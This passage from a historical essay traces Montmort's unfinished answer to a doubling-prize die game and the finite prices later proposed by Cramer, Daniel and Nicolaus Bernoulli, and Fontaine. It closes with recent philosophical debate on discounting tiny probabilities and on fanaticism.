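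He could have denied that Pierre would be able to pay. The largest prizes would then be worth less than their stated amounts, the expectation would be finite, and the lemma would still hold. Others later took up this idea.

Alternatively, Montmort could have denied that the series has a value. The lemma would then be true of every game that has an expectation, and the doubling game would not have one. He should have found this easy to consider, because he took a similar position on Le Her. In August 1714 he told Nicolaus that Paul's lot in that game was impossible to determine, since nobody could determine the best way for each player to play. The obstacle in the die game would have been different, and he would still have had to say what Paul should pay, but he was clearly willing to say that a well-defined game had no determinable value.

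Montmort mentioned neither way out. His position is inconsistent, but he did not present it as a solution. He said he couldn't believe one thing or give up another, and agreed that more work was needed. That was a reasonable response to a difficulty he had only just learned about, especially as Nicolaus's own solution would have mispriced lottery tickets.

### The answer that never came

A year later, on 22 March 1715, Montmort wrote on page 31 of a very long letter that he still had to discuss the two problems from page 402 of the book, and that he had jotted down enough to fill at least 16 pages. He said he did not have the strength to begin "such a great task" and would leave it for another time, because he wanted to omit nothing and, if he could, to end all their "algebraic or philosophical disputes". He gave no hint of his conclusions, but the length of his notes suggests that he no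 longer thought the problems easy.

By June 1715 Montmort was telling Nicolaus that the argument over Le Her was beginning to bore him. According to Bellhouse and Fillion, he turned from probability to infinite series at about this time, and most of his remaining letters to Nicolaus are about series. In 1717 he published a paper on them in the journal of the Royal Society, which the English mathematician Brook Taylor translated into Latin. The doubling game belongs to the same branch of mathematics, but Montmort did not go back to it.

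On 31 March 1716 Nicolaus asked Montmort for his thoughts on the last two problems and reminded him of his promise to leave nothing out. Montmort replied on 28 December. He admitted that he owed Nicolaus an answer on all five problems, but asked for more time "because I am absent-minded and lazy".

Laziness can't have been the whole reason, since Montmort still found time for Le Her. In July 1716 he had asked Taylor to read the printed letters on that game and judge whether he or Nicolaus was right. When Taylor misunderstood and seemed ready to do new research, Montmort wrote again that he only wanted a verdict. He already had an opinion on Le Her and wanted someone to confirm it, but he may not have formed one on the die game.

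Montmort died of smallpox in Paris on 7 October 1719, according to the biography *Pierre Rémond de Montmort*. Nobody has found the 16 pages, and Neugebauer notes that Nicolaus never mentions them again in his known letters.

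## Later answers and the dispute over unbounded expected value

Montmort expressed his doubts only in private letters, so readers of his book knew only the sentence calling the problem easy. The French naturalist Buffon mistook that sentence for a complete answer. In October 1730, after Cramer had told him about the game in Geneva, Buffon wrote that Montmort was content to give the fair price as the sum of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 and so on forever, or half of infinity. But Montmort's printed reply contains no total, the series belongs to Cramer's later coin game, and in private Montmort had refused to believe in an infinite price. Bernard Bru quotes Buffon's note in his commentary on Daniel Bernoulli's *Esquisse d’une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort* (1985), a French translation of Daniel's paper on the game.

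By 1730 Cramer, Nicolaus and Daniel were all looking for a finite price for the game, and each dropped an assumption that the infinite price depends on.

### Valuing money by its use

Cramer wrote to Nicolaus in May 1728 that mathematicians value money by its quantity, and sensible people by the use they can make of it. The infinite expectation comes from enormous prizes after very long runs of tails, and Cramer thought that such a prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins. He therefore counted every prize above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) coins as 2²⁴ coins. The first 24 terms of the game's expectation are then 1/2 each, which makes 12. The remaining terms are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, adding up to 1, so the price is 13 coins.

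Cramer knew that the cap was not exactly right, since 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times more. In a postscript he tried valuing a sum by its square root, so that 40 million coins give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The expected pleasure of the coin game is then

½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … ≈ 1.71.

The price is the sum whose loss would cause as much pain as the game is expected to give pleasure. That sum is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 coins. Cramer thought this was closer to what people would really pay than 13 coins.

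Daniel sent Nicolaus a fuller theory in July 1731 and published it in 1738. He assumed that the benefit of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to what the person already owns. Adding up such gains makes benefit grow as the logarithm of wealth. For a player who owns *a* ducats, the coin game is then worth

√(*a* + 1) × ⁴√(*a* + 2) × ⁸√(*a* + 4) × … − *a*.

This comes to 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 3 for one who owns ten, 4 for one who owns a little over a hundred and 6 for one who owns a thousand. Daniel counted earning power as wealth, so hardly anyone owns nothing in his sense. If a beggar would not give up begging for less than 100 gold pieces, Daniel counted him as owning 100 gold pieces.

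Nicolaus replied in April 1732 that the theory was most ingenious but "does not solve the knot of the problem", as translated in Nicolaus Bernoulli's correspondence. He wanted to know what one player owes the other in justice, not how much pleasure either gets. He argued that a game is fair if two players stake equal sums on equal terms, even though on Daniel's theory the loser is hurt more than the winner benefits. In Daniel's example of such a game, two men who each have 100 ducats bet 50 each on an even chance. Each man's prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats, so agreeing to play leaves him more than 13 ducats worse off. Daniel concluded that people should avoid gambling.

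Daniel did not really contest the point. In his published paper, he reported that Nicolaus approved of the theory for someone weighing his own prospects, but not for a judge who must decide what is fair to both parties. He added that he had said much the same himself. Montmort's lemma applies to the judge's case, since its proof divides a stake between two players. Daniel's theory cannot replace the lemma because it gives a rich Paul and a poor Paul different prices for the same game.

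The theory also works only for prizes that don't grow too fast. According to Neugebauer, the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that suitably larger prizes make the logarithmic value infinite as well. The same is true of any measure of benefit without an upper limit, so only a cap like Cramer's rules out an infinite value however fast the prizes grow.

### Treating small chances as nothing

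Nicolaus had told Cramer in July 1728 that the use of money was not the true reason people refuse the game. In his view, a person declines to pay 20 coins because he sees very little chance of winning more than 20 and regards the loss as certain, not because he is thinking about millions. To find the price, one would have to know how small a chance must be before it counts as nothing, and Nicolaus admitted that this was impossible to determine. He wrote that the limits are vague and that there is no reason to dismiss a chance of 1/100 sooner than one of 1/99.

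He tried to avoid the difficulty by reasoning that if a sensible man will not give 20 coins to play, he must think it impossible to win 20 or more. The prizes above 20 are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their combined chance is 1/32, so he must treat a chance of 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a chance of exactly 1/32. Dropping it along with the larger prizes leaves four terms of 1/2 and a price of 2 coins, while keeping it gives 2½, the figure in Nicolaus's letter of 1732.

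The reasoning fails because a man can refuse to pay a price without thinking it impossible to win that much. A man who thinks the game worth 2½ coins, for example, will not pay 3 for it. By the same argument, he must think it impossible to win 3 or more, although the chance of winning at least 4 coins is 1 in 4.

Cramer defended his method on practical grounds. He said he had only been looking for a reason that would persuade him, not guessing why other people refuse the game. He also said he could find his own limit by asking how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

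Neugebauer looked for that point by testing the coin game with different maximum prizes. If people ignore small chances, raising the maximum past a certain point should not change what they will pay. In 2007, economics students in Hanover bid their own money for the right to play, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The median bid was 1.50 euros when the top prize was 250 euros, 2.01 when it was 1,000, 2.00 when it was 10,000, and 1.85 when there was no stated limit. Student researchers also asked 361 people in a university restaurant for the most they would pay for versions with different limits. The median answer rose from 1 euro for a top prize of 10 euros to 2 for 16 and 3 for 32, then stayed at 3 for 50, 100 and 1,000. About 230 students in Granada, bidding real money, gave a median of 1.10 euros for the version with a 16-euro limit and between 1.50 and 2.00 for four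 higher limits.

Neugebauer concluded that people ignore chances smaller than 1/32, much as Nicolaus had supposed. The flat medians fit this, but it can't be the only reason people bid so little. In the 16-euro version, the chance of winning the top prize is 1/16, which is above that threshold, and the expectation is 3 euros. The Granada students' median bid was still barely above the 1 euro that every player is sure to get. In Hanover, people with higher incomes offered more, as Daniel's theory predicts. The restaurant answers were mostly hypothetical. Of the 99 people who named 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game when the researchers offered it at 5.

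### Limiting prizes to what the other player can pay

Before he worked out his theory of benefit, Daniel had proposed to solve the problem by asking how much the other player owns. Nicolaus objected in February 1730, asking what A would have to pay B immediately to withdraw if he were already obliged to play. Daniel replied in January 1731 that he still thought it necessary to know what the other player could pay, and that the problem was otherwise too vague for him to say more.

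Fontaine worked this idea out in 1764 in *Solution d'un problème sur les jeux de hasard*. Pierre puts his money on the table before play, and Paul can never win more than is there. If Pierre puts in *x* écus and Paul pays *y*, the pot is *x* + *y*. Fontaine supposed that Pierre has a million livres, or 333,333 écus. The pot then covers the prizes for the first 19 tosses, which each add half an écu to Paul's expectation, or 9½ écus in all. If heads has not come up by then, a 1 in 524,288 chance, Paul takes the whole pot when it does. The price Paul should pay is therefore a little over 10 écus, or about 30 livres.

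This answer comes closest to what Montmort wanted. Under it, the proof in his book applies to the game, because Fontaine's pot is a fixed stake for the two players to divide.

Fontaine's condition changes what Pierre has promised, though Fontaine thought it changed nothing in the problem because Pierre could always put in everything he owned. Nicolaus's question about withdrawing shows this, since a man who owes more than he has still owes the full amount. Pierre's limited wealth also doesn't explain why people refuse the game. Neugebauer quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that no sane Paul would pay the full expectation even to an honest Peter.

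### The same answers with a die

Every price in the letters from 1728 on is for the coin game. The table also gives the price each method yields for the die game with doubling prizes.

| Method | Coin game | Die game |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer, prizes capped at 2²⁴ | 13 | about 264,000 |
| Cramer, square roots | 2.9 | no finite price |
| Nicolaus, ignoring late throws with a combined chance of 1/32 or less | 2½ | about 6,800 |
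| Daniel, player owning nothing | 2 | 32 |
| Fontaine, opponent with a million livres | about 10 | about 15,000 |

Cramer's preferred solution, which takes the pleasure from a sum of money to be proportional to its square root, fails when the game is played with a die. Each term in the expected pleasure is then √2 × 5/6, or about 1.18, times the one before, so the total is infinite. This fault does not appear in the simpler coin game that Cramer used.

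His cap makes the price finite but still high, at about 264,000 coins. Prizes won within the first 25 throws contribute about 88,000 coins. The chance of a longer game is about 1 in 95, so the capped prize of 16,777,216 coins adds another 176,000. Anyone who paid the full price would come out ahead only by missing on the first 19 throws, which happens about once in 32 games.

In the coin game, almost any cut-off gives a small price. With the die, where the terms keep growing, the price depends mainly on the cut-off. If Nicolaus had ignored chances of 1/31 or less, instead of 1/32 or less, his coin price would have stayed at 2½, but his die price would have fallen from about 6,800 to 4,100 because 19 throws would count instead of 20. Fontaine's method is just as sensitive to the change of game. For 20 écus to be a fair price, Pierre would need about 275 billion écus on the table in the coin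 game, but only 25 écus with the die.

Daniel's logarithm does best. It gives a price of 32 coins for the doubling prizes, because the player misses five times on average before the first six, and 2⁵ is 32. For the tripling prizes the price is 3⁵, or 243. But the price rises steeply with the player's wealth. By Daniel's reasoning, a man who owned 1,000 ducats should be willing to pay more than 500 for the die game, although he would lose money at that price about four times in five.

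### Discounting and fanaticism

Philosophers have recently taken up the conflict again, often replacing the coins with benefits to other people. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should count very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He calls this view Nicolausian discounting. He thinks that people who always maximise expected utility, which is the expectation of benefit rather than money, will in some situations almost certainly end up poor for no good reason. According to Wikipedia's article *Nicolausian discounting*, the 1714 sentence that Monton translates comes from Nicolaus's letter to Montmort.

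Monton would ignore only far smaller chances than Nicolaus would. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives his suggested threshold as 1 in 2 quadrillion, and reports that he lets people choose their own within reason. If we ignore late throws once their combined chance falls below that figure, the coin game is worth 25½ coins, but the die game is worth a 43-digit number of coins. Someone who ignores small chances and wants a moderate price for the die game must either set a much higher threshold or, like Daniel, also hold that extra coins matter less and less.

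Discounting has trouble with ordinary gambles too. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but every outcome is improbable enough to ignore, which leaves no outcomes to use in valuing it. Nicolaus's treatment of lottery tickets had a similar fault. Pruss offers an amendment to rescue discounting, but Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that one way of separating the harmless cases from the troublesome ones lets tiny chances of vast prizes dominate again.

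Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends the opposite view, which he calls fanaticism, that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. He argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to serious problems. Its opponents have to turn down attractive trade-offs, for example, and must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to minute differences in probability. Nicolaus's price for the die game shows this kind of sensitivity, dropping by 40 per cent when the threshold moves from 1/32 to 1/31.

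Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every position has a serious drawback. Exchanging a certain gain for a 99 per cent chance of a vastly larger one looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 exchanges of this kind, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who accepts every exchange and the final result is reckless, while someone who refuses an exchange is timid, because he passes up an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning it. The remaining possibility is to accept each exchange but deny that the final gamble is better than the original certain gain, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

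Montmort's lemma, applied to sums of money, implies that every one of these exchanges is worth making if the prizes grow fast enough. That puts him on Wilkinson's side, although Montmort's preface warned against long shots. He refused to believe in an infinite advantage, but the fanaticism Wilkinson defends concerns finite prizes. Montmort could therefore have accepted long shots at finite prizes of any size and still denied that the doubling game has a price. But Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that it is difficult to limit fanaticism to finite prizes because, on minimal further assumptions, any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good for certain, and nobody can be completely sure that infinite goods are impossible.

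In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On such a view, two reasonable people could put very different values on the same small chance of a large prize. Nicolaus and Montmort would still have had to find a price fair to both players.
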